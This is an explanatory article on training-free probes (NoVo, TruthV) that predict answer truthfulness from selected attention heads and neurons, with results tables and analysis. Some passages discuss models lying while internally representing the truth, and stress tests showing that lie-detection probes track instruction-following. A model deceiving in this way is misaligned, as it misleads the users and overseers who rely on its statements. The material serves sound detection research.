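# Training-free probes: predicting truthfulness from model components chosen with a few labelled examples

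## What training-free probes read and what they need

A training-free probe uses the activations of a few of a language model's internal components to predict whether an answer is true. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe's builder picks the components by counting or averaging over a small set of questions with known answers, without training a classifier. The answer being tested may be written by the model or supplied by a tester.

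*NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reads attention heads this way. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TruthV, which reads single neurons. Other work reads a direction in activation space, found by subtracting one average activation from another. Nearly all the tests of NoVo and TruthV use multiple-choice questions, or tasks recast in that form, on models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger frontier models.

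Probes look inside a language model because the probability it assigns to an answer depends on a lot besides truth. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The log-likelihood baseline chooses the candidate with the highest probability. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, showed that sentence length and word frequency strongly affect this probability. Under OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model, "The Earth is flat" had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which makes the false sentence nearly 18,000 times as probable as the true one. They note that probability can still help to decide between two similar sentences.

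### The parts of the model that matter here

A model of the usual kind (a decoder-only transformer) cuts text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that many of these experiments use. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so every token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector $x_l$ at one token after layer $l$ is

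$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m_l$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head derives a vector from the current token and from each earlier one, assigns a weight to each token, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers at each token.

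The MLP block processes one token at a time and consists of neurons, about 11,000 per layer in the same model. Neuron $i$ computes its activation, a single number $k_i$, from the incoming vector. Each neuron also has a fixed value vector $v_i$, and the block's output is the sum $m = \sum_i k_i v_i$. The activation $k_i$ therefore sets how much of $v_i$ the model adds to the residual stream.

NoVo, TruthV and many trained probes read all of this at the last token of the text. In a decoder, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole question and answer. Ho and colleagues add that using the last token avoids having to locate the factual claim in the text. However, *Not One Belief* (2026), summarising earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, notes that the truth signal concentrates in the tokens of the exact answer. Those tokens are at or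 near the end of a short multiple-choice option, but they may not be in a long free-form reply.

### The trained probe

The established way to read truth from activations is to train a classifier on them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, set out its most common form, logistic regression. Let $h_i$ be the activation vector of example $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the example is true and 0 if it is false, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the weight vector $\theta$ that minimises

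$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^\top h_i)\right) \right].$$

The probe then classifies a new example as true when $\theta^\top h \geq 0$. If $h$ is a residual-stream vector in a 7-billion-parameter model, $\theta$ has about 4,000 weights to fit.

Azaria and Mitchell's early probe was considerably bigger. It was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or roughly 1.1 million weights. Their data were 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, inventions and chemical elements. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the probe could not rely on facts about one subject. With the best of five layers, picked after the fact, average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7B, where guessing gives about 50%. The other four layers gave 64 to 69% on OPT-6.7b and 71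 to 81% on Llama-2-7B. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled sentences in the prompt and asking it whether another was true gave only 54%.

The same paper also measures how much such a network can memorise. The probe reached 86.4% on its own training data with the true labels, and still reached 62.5% with randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn. So most of the fit reflected real structure in the activations, but a probe of this size can also fit noise. *Not One Belief* repeats the general warning that a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model's representation encodes. Liu, Chen and colleagues saw a related failure with logistic regression: a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had 82% accuracy there but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Training-free probes are appealing largely because they leave less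 room for this kind of overfitting, though whether they do overfit less has to be tested.

### Accuracy, guessing and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the verdict is right, means little without the guessing rate. For a question with $k$ options, the guessing rate is $1/k$; if $k$ varies within a dataset, it is the average of $1/k$ over the questions. Liu and colleagues test TruthV on datasets with two to eight options, so the guessing rate ranges from 50% down to 12.5%. An accuracy of 55% is barely better than guessing when there are two options, but very good when there are eight.

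When a probe gives each answer a score and has to judge it alone, accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the verdict is "true". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) removes that dependence. With $s^+$ for the score of a random true example and $s^-$ for that of a random false one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

A value of 1 means that every true example scores above every false one, 0.5 is the value expected from random guessing, and 0 means that every true example scores below every false one.

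Accuracy and AUROC can diverge considerably. Azaria and Mitchell also ran their probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Depending on the layer, accuracy was only 56 to 64%, while AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76. The probe ranked the sentences better than it classified them because it labelled about 70% of them true when only about half were. After they used labels for 30% of the sentences (about 70 extra labels) to set a better threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65 and 71%.

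### The recipe in four steps

Training-free probes for attention heads and for neurons follow the same procedure.

1. Run labelled examples through the model. These form the support set, often 30 questions. For a multiple-choice question, the builder puts the question in front of each candidate answer, runs every combination separately, and records the reading of every component at the last token.
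2. Score every component. If $r_c(i,j)$ is the reading of component $c$ on candidate $j$ of question $i$, and $l_i$ is the position of the correct answer, the score over $n$ questions is the component's accuracy when used alone:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\arg\max_j r_c(i,j) = l_i\right]$$

   where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. A second score, with argmin in place of argmax, catches components whose reading is lowest on the correct answer.
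3. Keep the best-scoring components and discard the rest.
4. Combine their readings on a new case, typically by letting each component vote for one candidate and taking the candidate with the most votes.

Suppose the support set has 30 questions with four options each. A component that gives its highest reading to the right answer 18 times scores 0.6 and will probably pass step 3, since guessing would get only 7 or 8 right. In NoVo the component is a head and the reading is the length of its output vector; in TruthV it is a neuron and the reading is its activation. Difference-of-means methods change the middle of the procedure. They subtract the average activation of the false examples from that of the true ones, then measure how far a new activation extends in the resulting direction.

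### What "training-free" means

"Training-free" means that no optimiser fits any parameters. There is no loss function or weight vector $\theta$, and steps 2 and 3 consist of counting and sorting. The method still needs labels. Liu and colleagues contrast TruthV with supervised probes, which "require labeled data and classifier training", but TruthV removes only the need for classifier training.

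Choosing components by their accuracy on labelled questions is still supervised learning, but over a small set of candidates. In Llama-2-7B, there are 2,048 candidates for heads (1,024 heads, each in an argmax and an argmin version), and the labels determine which are kept. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same criticism of Attention Tracker, which uses selected attention heads to detect malicious instructions hidden in the data that a model processes. The paper notes that earlier work calls Attention Tracker "training-free" although it relies on a labelled training set to select the heads, and that a mismatch between this set and the eventual task can cause poor performance.

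Ho and colleagues call NoVo "zero-shot", a term that is easy to misread in the same way. It means that the prompt contains no worked examples, but NoVo still uses the 30 labelled questions to select model components.

The natural way to choose how many components to keep and how large to make the support set is to try several values on labelled data. Ho and colleagues did this openly, with 200 labelled examples per dataset. They held out part of the 200 to compare settings and excluded all of them from the final tests, which is clean practice, but the 30-question recipe still came from a search that used several times as many questions. Liu and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons because average accuracy over their four main models peaked around that value, and then reported results for those same models at that setting. Anyone who reuses the published settings needs only the 30 labels,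 provided that the settings suit the new model and task.

It is hard to guess how much a probe gains when its settings are chosen using labelled examples that aren't counted, but the gain was not trivial in a related setting. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested methods that learn a task from a few examples, and used only those examples to choose the methods' settings. The performance of ADAPET, a leading method at the time, fell by 2 to 10% across eight tasks.

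Some methods use no labels. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and ranking candidate answers by it requires only the model. Judging a single answer also requires a threshold, which Liu, Chen and colleagues tuned on labelled training data for a similar probability score. Unlike a training-free probe, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fits its parameters by optimisation, but it needs no truth labels for the fitting because it checks only whether the verdicts on opposite versions of a statement are consistent.

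| Method | Truth labels | Parameters fitted by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | yes | yes |
| Training-free probe | yes | no |
| CCS | no | yes |
| Ranking answers by perplexity | no | no |

### True, believed and honest

Whether an answer matches the facts, whether the model represents it as true, and whether the model is honest are three separate questions. A model is honest when it outputs what it represents as true, so one that has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it is wrong but honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) addresses the opposite failure, in which a model asserts a falsehood while internally representing the correct answer. The paper's experiments use MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from knowledge.

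"Belief" is hard to define for a language model, and researchers who use the word usually tie it to something they can check. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the stance it takes consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question to confirm it. They count any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it fits a character the model is playing.

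The labels in a support set record the first of these things, truth. But a component can only carry information that the model has, so a good selection presumably finds components that track what the model represents as true, on questions where this agrees with the answer key. If the model represents a false claim as true, such a probe will tend to classify it as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate notation for the distribution of truth labels in a dataset and the distribution in the model, and allows "neither" as a label alongside true and false.

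A component may also track something that merely correlates with truth in the support set. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that its own truth probes may be following coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes for this problem, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the model gets a sum and a formatting rule that only the wrong answer obeys. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, which suggests that they were largely tracking obedience to instructions. The exception was a probe whose output was inverted on several of the other tests. The group concludes that current lie detection probes are "far from reliable", although a logistic regression they trained on examples where truth and obedience conflict did pass.

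They did not test voting heads or neurons, but step 2 of the recipe does nothing to prevent the same problem. If the true answer is also the more fluent one in most of the 30 questions, a head that responds to fluency will score as well as one that responds to truth, and the selection will keep both.

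## Selecting attention heads by the size of their output

NoVo, short for Norm Voting, reduces each attention head to one number, the length of its output vector at the last token. Ho and colleagues expected this number to be useful because earlier work had separated true from false text with probes trained on single heads, and because in computer vision the length of a network's final feature vector correlates with image quality. Neither finding gives much reason to think that length should correlate with truth in a language model, so the case for the method rests almost entirely on its results.

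### The head norm

For a text of $s$ tokens, the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the last token is the weighted average $c^{l,h} = \sum_{j=1}^{s} a_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is the vector that the head derives from token $j$ and $a_j$ is that token's weight. The head norm is the length of this output:

$$T^{l,h} = \lVert c^{l,h} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d'} \left(c^{l,h}_k\right)^2}$$

where $d'$ is the number of entries in the vector.

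The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the norm can't exceed the length of the longest $u_j$. The norm is large when the head puts most of its weight on tokens with long vectors or spreads it over vectors that point the same way, and small when the vectors cancel out.

The norm ignores the direction of the output. If a head produced some vector $w$ on true answers and $-w$ on false ones, a linear probe could separate the two perfectly, but the norms would be identical, so NoVo couldn't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues object more broadly that the norm is a coarse summary of a whole head and doesn't reveal which directions inside the head respond to the content.

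NoVo compares each head's norms only across the candidate answers to one question, so it needs several candidates. It doesn't use a fixed threshold because the norms have no fixed scale, although most fall between 0.5 and 3.

Ho and colleagues also tried the same procedure on the norms of other internal vectors in Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, head outputs gave an accuracy of 78.1%. The attention block's output, taken after the model has mixed the heads, gave 60.5%, and vectors from the MLP block gave 47 to 48%. Ho and colleagues suggest that mixing blends the heads that carry information about truthfulness with those that don't, and that a vector with more dimensions leaves more room for unrelated changes. The number of norms available may also matter. Each layer has 32 head outputs but only one mixed output, so the procedure had 1,024 head norms to choose from but only 32 mixed-output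 norms, which leaves very few to vote.

### Selection and voting

NoVo follows the four-step recipe described earlier, with head norms as the readings. For each head, it computes two accuracies on the 30 labelled questions, one from picking the answer with the largest norm and one from picking the answer with the smallest norm. It keeps the more accurate direction and uses that accuracy as the head's score.

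NoVo then discards the heads that score below the 85th percentile. On a new question, each remaining head votes for the candidate that gives it the largest or smallest output, depending on the head's direction, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Selecting the heads takes less than 10 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Ho and colleagues report that between 183 and 261 of Mistral-7B-Instruct's 1,024 heads vote, depending on the dataset, with 251 voting on TruthfulQA. A cutoff at the 85th percentile should keep only about 154, and the extra heads are probably due to ties. A head's accuracy on 30 questions can take only 31 values, so dozens of heads can share the cutoff score, and the method keeps all of them.

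This made-up example has three heads and five questions, each with options A, B and C. Each cell gives the option for which the head's output has the highest norm, then the option for which it has the lowest.

| Question | Right answer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A / B | C / A | B / A |
| 2 | C | C / A | B / C | A / B |
| 3 | B | B / C | A / B | B / C |
| 4 | A | A / C | A / B | A / C |
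| 5 | C | B / A | A / C | C / A |
| Right by highest norm | | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Right by lowest norm | | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Heads 1 and 3 become argmax voters and head 2 becomes an argmin voter. A percentile cut makes little sense with three heads, so suppose we keep them all. On a new question, the norms for A, B and C are 1.2, 1.9 and 1.4 in head 1, which votes for B, the highest. In head 2 they are 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1, so it votes for B, the lowest. In head 3 they are 2.3, 2.0 and 1.8, so it votes for A, the highest. Head 3's vote counts the same as the others even though its vectors are the longest, so B wins by two votes to one.

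The majority also gets all five of the original questions right, although no head does so alone, because at most one head is wrong on any question. (A score on the questions used for selection isn't a fair test, of course.)

### Results on TruthfulQA

The main results come from TruthfulQA's MC1 format, which has 817 questions with one correct option each. TruthfulQA has no training set, so Ho and colleagues used 30 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, to choose the heads.

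| Model | Log-likelihood baseline | NoVo |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.86% | 78.09% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.27% | 70.13% |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.64% | 69.89% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.48% | 69.16% |

The table indicates that the four models' heads carried a good deal of information about the right answer that their output probabilities didn't reflect. All four models date from 2023, so the table doesn't show how well current systems answer these questions.

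Liu and colleagues replicated the result when they ran NoVo as a baseline for their own method. They got 70.01% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost exactly the original figure. On TruthfulQA, NoVo also beat log-likelihood with the other six models they tried, including Qwen3-4B from 2025, where NoVo scored 68.67% and log-likelihood 35.74%.

TruthfulQA is a favourable benchmark for this comparison, because its questions tend to prompt false answers that a model is likely to have seen often. Its creators also filtered about 53% of the questions against GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to make them harder. Ho and colleagues found a lead of about 20 points on both the filtered and the unfiltered questions, so the filtering probably doesn't explain the gap. But the unfiltered questions are misleading in the same way, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to misleading questions.

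NoVo beat log-likelihood in all 38 of the benchmark's topic categories on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It scored lowest, just under 30%, in two "confusion" categories, one of which covers minor celebrities who share a name with someone more famous. Ho and colleagues conclude that NoVo can't overcome the limits of the underlying model. This seems right, because if the model has mixed up two people, selecting heads won't separate them.

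### Other datasets, and the losses

On nine reasoning datasets and the same four models, NoVo beat log-likelihood in 30 of 36 cases. The gains varied widely. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 31.69% to 67.57% on CosmosQA (causes and effects in short narratives) and from 31.53% to 66.09% on QASC (eight-option science questions). On CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-2-7B rose only from 49.98% to 52.11%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

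The six losses fall on three datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Log-likelihood | NoVo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75.28% | 63.35% |
| HellaSwag | Llama-2-7B | 71.59% | 70.53% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | Llama-2-7B | 76.99% | 71.92% |
| PIQA | Vicuna-7B | 74.86% | 74.37% |
| CICERO v1 (inferences about dialogues) | Llama-2-7B | 38.34% | 29.52% |
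| CICERO v1 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.74% | 36.01% |

Averages can hide losses of this size. Ho and colleagues report an average drop of 0.7 points on HellaSwag and PIQA across four further models. That average includes an 11-point loss on HellaSwag for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and a 9-point gain for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3-8B lost 15 points on QASC, which belongs to a group of datasets with an average gain of 20 points.

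They also tested NoVo on Adversarial GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with deliberately perturbed text. Accuracy mostly improved there too, but the results on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, look odd because three models all scored exactly 63.26%. The simplest explanation is that NoVo gave the same answer for nearly every pair of questions on all three, in which case its gains of 9 and 20 points over log-likelihood on two of the models had little to do with the content of the questions.

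NoVo's lead also depends on how the baseline is computed. On HellaSwag with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Liu and colleagues got nearly the same NoVo accuracy as the original paper (59.80% against 59.49%), but their log-likelihood baseline scored 47.57% instead of 56.30%, so NoVo's lead grew from 3 points to 12. With their baselines, NoVo won on HellaSwag on all seven models, but its PIQA losses recurred on five of them, and it also lost on QASC on three.

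NoVo's lead is smaller against a stronger baseline, PriDe, which corrects a model's bias towards particular option letters in multiple-choice questions. Ho and colleagues compared the two methods on three exam-style datasets and three models. NoVo was ahead in six of the nine comparisons, by at most about 4 points, and behind by about 2 points in the other three. Correcting the output probabilities thus recovered most of what NoVo gained on those datasets. The comparison didn't include TruthfulQA, where NoVo's gain was much larger, so it's hard to tell how much of that gain would remain against a similar baseline.

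Ho and colleagues examined individual errors on PIQA with Llama-2-7B. NoVo tended to fail where both options were possible and only a stereotype favoured one. In one item, the correct answer is that a bucket can hold paint and the wrong answer is that it can hold acid, though many buckets can hold acid. In another, soap "can clean a car" is marked correct and soap "can clean mold" is marked wrong. Log-likelihood got these right, presumably because the stereotypical phrase is also more common. NoVo did better when one option was plainly false, as in "lipstick can be used to write words" against "to speak words". Ho and colleagues also note that NoVo answers unpredictably when two options mean the same thing.

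This account is plausible and fits the TruthfulQA result well, since following the usual association leads to wrong answers there. But it is based on a few examples. Nobody counted how many PIQA items need a stereotype, and the account doesn't obviously explain the 12-point loss on HellaSwag.

### Why many weak heads make a good vote

Single heads are poor predictors. On TruthfulQA, the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 37.29% when used alone. The 251 selected heads averaged only about 41% individually, but their joint vote reached 78.09%. The best single head scored 69.77%, but identifying it requires the TruthfulQA labels themselves.

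A vote can be right far more often than its individual voters because the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other option, even if that is less than half. Suppose a question has five options, and 251 voters each have a 41% chance of being right, with their mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong options. The right answer then gets about 103 votes on average, and each wrong one gets about 37. If the voters made their mistakes independently, the right answer would win almost every time.

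The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a choice between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters are independent of each other, the chance of a correct majority grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

NoVo stops well short of certainty, so its voters must share many of their mistakes. A simple model indicates how much this matters. Take questions with two options and voters who are each right 60% of the time. On a fraction $\rho$ of the questions, all the voters copy one common vote, which is also right 60% of the time. On the rest they vote independently. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then exactly $\rho$, and the majority is right with probability

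$$\rho \times 0.6 + (1-\rho)\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the accuracy of a majority of $n$ independent voters.

| Voters | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| 251 | 99.9% | 92% | 80% |
| Limit for very many | 100% | 92% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from 101 voters to 251 raises accuracy by only one point, and accuracy never exceeds 80%, however many voters are added. Real heads don't share their errors in this all-or-nothing way, but their accuracy should plateau similarly. When Ho and colleagues added voters one at a time, starting with the best, accuracy on TruthfulQA levelled off at about 240 voters.

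There is good reason to expect heads to err together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors who hear the same misleading testimony violate this assumption, even if each reasons carefully. Similarly, heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and if the model has learned a misconception, many of its heads will presumably reflect it.

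Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, measured how similar the heads within each layer are by training a logistic-regression probe on each head and correlating the probes' outputs. The average correlation was 0.65 in Llama-2-7B, 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. By their measure of effective rank, the 32 heads of a Llama-2-7B layer carried about as much distinct information as six uncorrelated heads, and those of a Llama-3.1-8B layer about as much as four. Averaging the five best heads in each layer, instead of using only the best one, changed AUROC by at most 0.1 points.

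These correlations shouldn't be used directly in the table above, because they are between the probes' outputs rather than their errors. Two probes that were always right would have perfectly correlated outputs but no shared errors. The correlations also come only from heads in the same layer, and from trained probes that use the whole output vector. NoVo's voters use norms and are spread over many layers, so their errors may overlap less.

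Ho and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing voters. They grouped NoVo's voters into six clusters by which TruthfulQA questions they got wrong. Accuracy held up fairly well when they removed voters evenly from all six clusters, but when they removed one cluster at a time, it dropped sharply once a whole cluster was gone. So it matters which mistakes a head makes as well as how many. NoVo scores each head separately, so it selects a head that duplicates 50 others as readily as one that corrects their mistakes.

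### What the head norms respond to

To find out why the norms correlate with truth, Ho and colleagues plotted each token's contribution to a voter's output and how the norms for the correct answer and a wrong one compare at each position. They distinguish two types of voter. Type 1 attends mostly to full stops and other final tokens, and Ho and colleagues interpret it as measuring sentence structure, including whether a proposition is complete. Type 2 attends to associations between particular tokens, such as "can" and "fly". For some voters, the norm was up to 83% higher on the correct answer where a claim was completed or a relevant association appeared. In a question about whether police in the United States may lie, the correct answer's lead in norm grew at "it depends on the circumstances" and shrank as the sentence went on.

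Used alone, the two types do about equally well on TruthfulQA, at 42% for Type 1 and 39% for Type 2. The division is an interpretation of plots, and some Type 2 voters seemed to attend to tokens at random. It can be tested, though, because if it is right, removing the full stop at the end of each text should hurt performance most on datasets where Type 1 voters dominate.

| Dataset | Share of voters that are Type 1 | Change in accuracy without the full stop (points) |
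|---|---|---|
| QASC | 80% | −34.87 |
| HellaSwag | 74% | −16.21 |
| TruthfulQA | 66% | −25.34 |
| CosmosQA | 58% | −17.05 |
| CICERO v2 | 54% | 0 |
| PIQA | 35% | 0 |
| Social IQA | 34% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 25% | −0.04 |

The prediction mostly holds. The four datasets with the highest share of Type 1 voters all lost heavily, and the others lost nothing or almost nothing. The exact zeros are suspicious, because changing the last token of every text should flip at least a few answers, even if Type 1 voters are a minority. Perhaps many of those texts had no final full stop to remove, in which case the zeros are no evidence about the voter types, but some of the PIQA answers printed in the paper do end with one.

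The losses are large enough to eliminate NoVo's advantage on two datasets. Subtracting these losses from the main results for Mistral-7B-Instruct leaves 52.75% on TruthfulQA and 31.22% on QASC, both slightly below the log-likelihood baseline.

NoVo can't be measuring punctuation alone, because when every candidate ends in a full stop, a head that responded only to the full stop would respond the same way to true and false answers. The full stop probably matters because it gives all the candidates the same last token. Without it, NoVo compares the norm at "furniture" with the norm at "clothes", and those can differ for reasons unrelated to which answer is correct. On this reading, the model gathers information about the whole answer at the full stop, and the ablation removes the position where NoVo reads it. Choosing new heads on text without full stops would be a good check, because a recovery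 in accuracy would show that the loss came from applying heads to a different kind of text from the one used to select them.

The information at the full stop may not be about truth, because the selection could have picked heads that respond to fluency or some other correlate of truth. The TruthfulQA voters came from ARC-Easy, so a stylistic cue would have to mark the correct answers in both datasets, which makes that explanation less likely. The PIQA examples also suggest that NoVo isn't simply picking the most familiar phrase. But separating truth from general plausibility would require pairs of answers that have the same form and differ only in a fact. The full-stop test isn't designed for that, and mainly provides evidence about where the heads hold their information.

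### Fixed directions and weighted votes

Ho and colleagues also tested two variants of NoVo that don't choose a direction for each head. NoVo-A uses the highest norm for every head, and NoVo-B uses the lowest. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, NoVo-A scored 62.06% and NoVo-B 62.79%, compared with 69.16% for the full method. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, NoVo-A scored 72.58% and NoVo-B 76.74%, compared with 78.09% for the full method. Across four models and eight datasets, the full method beat both variants in 27 of 32 cases, and it never scored more than 2 points below the better variant.

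NoVo-B is notable for working at all. Many heads have a smaller output on the correct answer, so truer text does not generally produce a larger output. Letting each head have its own direction also adds heads to the vote that a fixed rule would miss, which may help to vary the errors.

NoVo-F removes the two settings that the original recipe needs, the number of questions and the percentile. It measures every head's accuracy on the whole training set and drops the heads that do worse than guessing. Each remaining head $c$ gets a weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1 according to its accuracy, and the prediction is the candidate with the greatest total weight:

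$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_j \sum_c w_c\,[a_c = j]$$

where $a_c$ is the candidate that head $c$ picks and the bracket counts 1 or 0, as before.

NoVo-F beat the 30-question version in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement on TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct was small, from 78.09% to 79.44%. The largest improvement was on QASC with Llama-2-7B, from 35.42% to 52.38%. NoVo-F also reduced the deficit considerably in the two biggest losses to log-likelihood on HellaSwag and PIQA. It scored 71.77% on HellaSwag with Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 75.28% for log-likelihood, and 74.92% on PIQA with Llama-2-7B, against 76.99%. Noisy selection from 30 questions therefore explains part of those losses, but some of the deficit remains even with every available label.

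NoVo-F is training-free in that no optimiser sets the weights. But it uses a full training set, often thousands of labelled questions, which makes a trained probe a realistic alternative. Because each weight depends only on that head's own accuracy, NoVo-F does not account for correlated errors, so 50 heads that make the same mistakes still get 50 weighted votes.

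## Selecting single neurons by their activation

Norm voting worked much worse on vectors from the MLP blocks than on attention heads. But TruthV, which uses the activations of single neurons in the same blocks, beats NoVo in most comparisons. MLP blocks therefore seem to carry information about truth that is lost when a whole vector is reduced to its length.

### What one neuron contributes

An MLP block's output is the sum $m = \sum_i k_i v_i$ of its neurons' value vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation. For the gated blocks of recent models, Liu and colleagues write the activation as

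$$k_i = f\!\left(w_{\text{gate},i}^\top h\right)\left(w_{\text{up},i}^\top h\right)$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the block at one token. Besides its value vector, neuron $i$ has two vectors that also stay fixed after the model's training. The gate vector $w_{\text{gate},i}$ and the up vector $w_{\text{up},i}$ each turn $h$ into a single number, which is large when $h$ extends far in that vector's direction.

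The function $f$ is fixed. In SwiGLU, a common design whose use *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, it is $f(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when it is large and negative. So the gate vector mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the up vector determines the sign and much of the size of the activation. If the gate product is 2 and the up product is −3, the activation is about 1.76 × (−3) = −5.3, and the block subtracts 5.3 times $v_i$. If the gate product is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.2.

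This view of an MLP block comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which compares the block to a memory. The paper conjectures that a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text and that its value vector represents the tokens likely to follow. In that account, activations are never negative, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that activations in gated models can be strongly positive or negative.

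They also note that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{up},i}$ and $v_i$ changes the sign of the activation $k_i$ but leaves the product $k_i v_i$, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore arbitrary. This matters for TruthV because a neuron whose activation is highest on correct answers in one copy of a model would be lowest on them in an equivalent copy with these signs reversed.

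### TruthV's procedure

TruthV applies the four-step recipe to activations. It reads the activation $k_i$ of every neuron in every layer at the last token of each candidate answer. Over the 30 labelled questions, it counts how often each neuron has its highest activation on the correct answer, ranks all the neurons in one list by this count and keeps the top 0.1%. In Llama-2-7B, that is about 350 of 352,000 neurons. On a new question, each selected neuron votes for the candidate on which its activation is highest, and TruthV chooses the candidate with the most votes.

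The argmin version does the same with the lowest activation. NoVo gives each head its own direction and pools the votes, whereas standard TruthV uses only voters that share the same direction.

The method compares a neuron's activations only between candidate answers to the same question, because the neuron's usual activation varies from question to question. When activations are pooled across questions, those for true and false answers overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues describe the method in terms of value vectors, but the vote does not use $v_i$, because it is the same for every candidate and only the activation differs.

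Ties are a bigger problem here than in NoVo, because 352,000 neurons share the 31 possible scores. A strict cut at 0.1% will normally fall inside a large group of neurons with equal scores, so something other than accuracy, such as their order in memory, determines which of them vote.

### Results on ten datasets

Liu and colleagues used TruthfulQA and nine reasoning datasets, with Ho and colleagues' instructions and 30 labelled questions for each. These accuracies are averages over all ten datasets; guessing would give 29.08%.

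| Model | Log-likelihood | NoVo | TruthV, argmax | TruthV, argmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.69% | 57.82% | 65.98% | 65.70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.25% | 61.67% | 70.33% | 70.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62% | 52.27% | 58.03% | 55.48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.98% | 63.26% | 70.28% | 69.78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32% | 60.38% | 70.08% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.05% | 71.93% | 78.36% | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 44.18% | 62.78% | 70.23% | – |

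The first four models are the main ones, and the other three are for testing whether the method still works on larger models. All seven are instruction-tuned.

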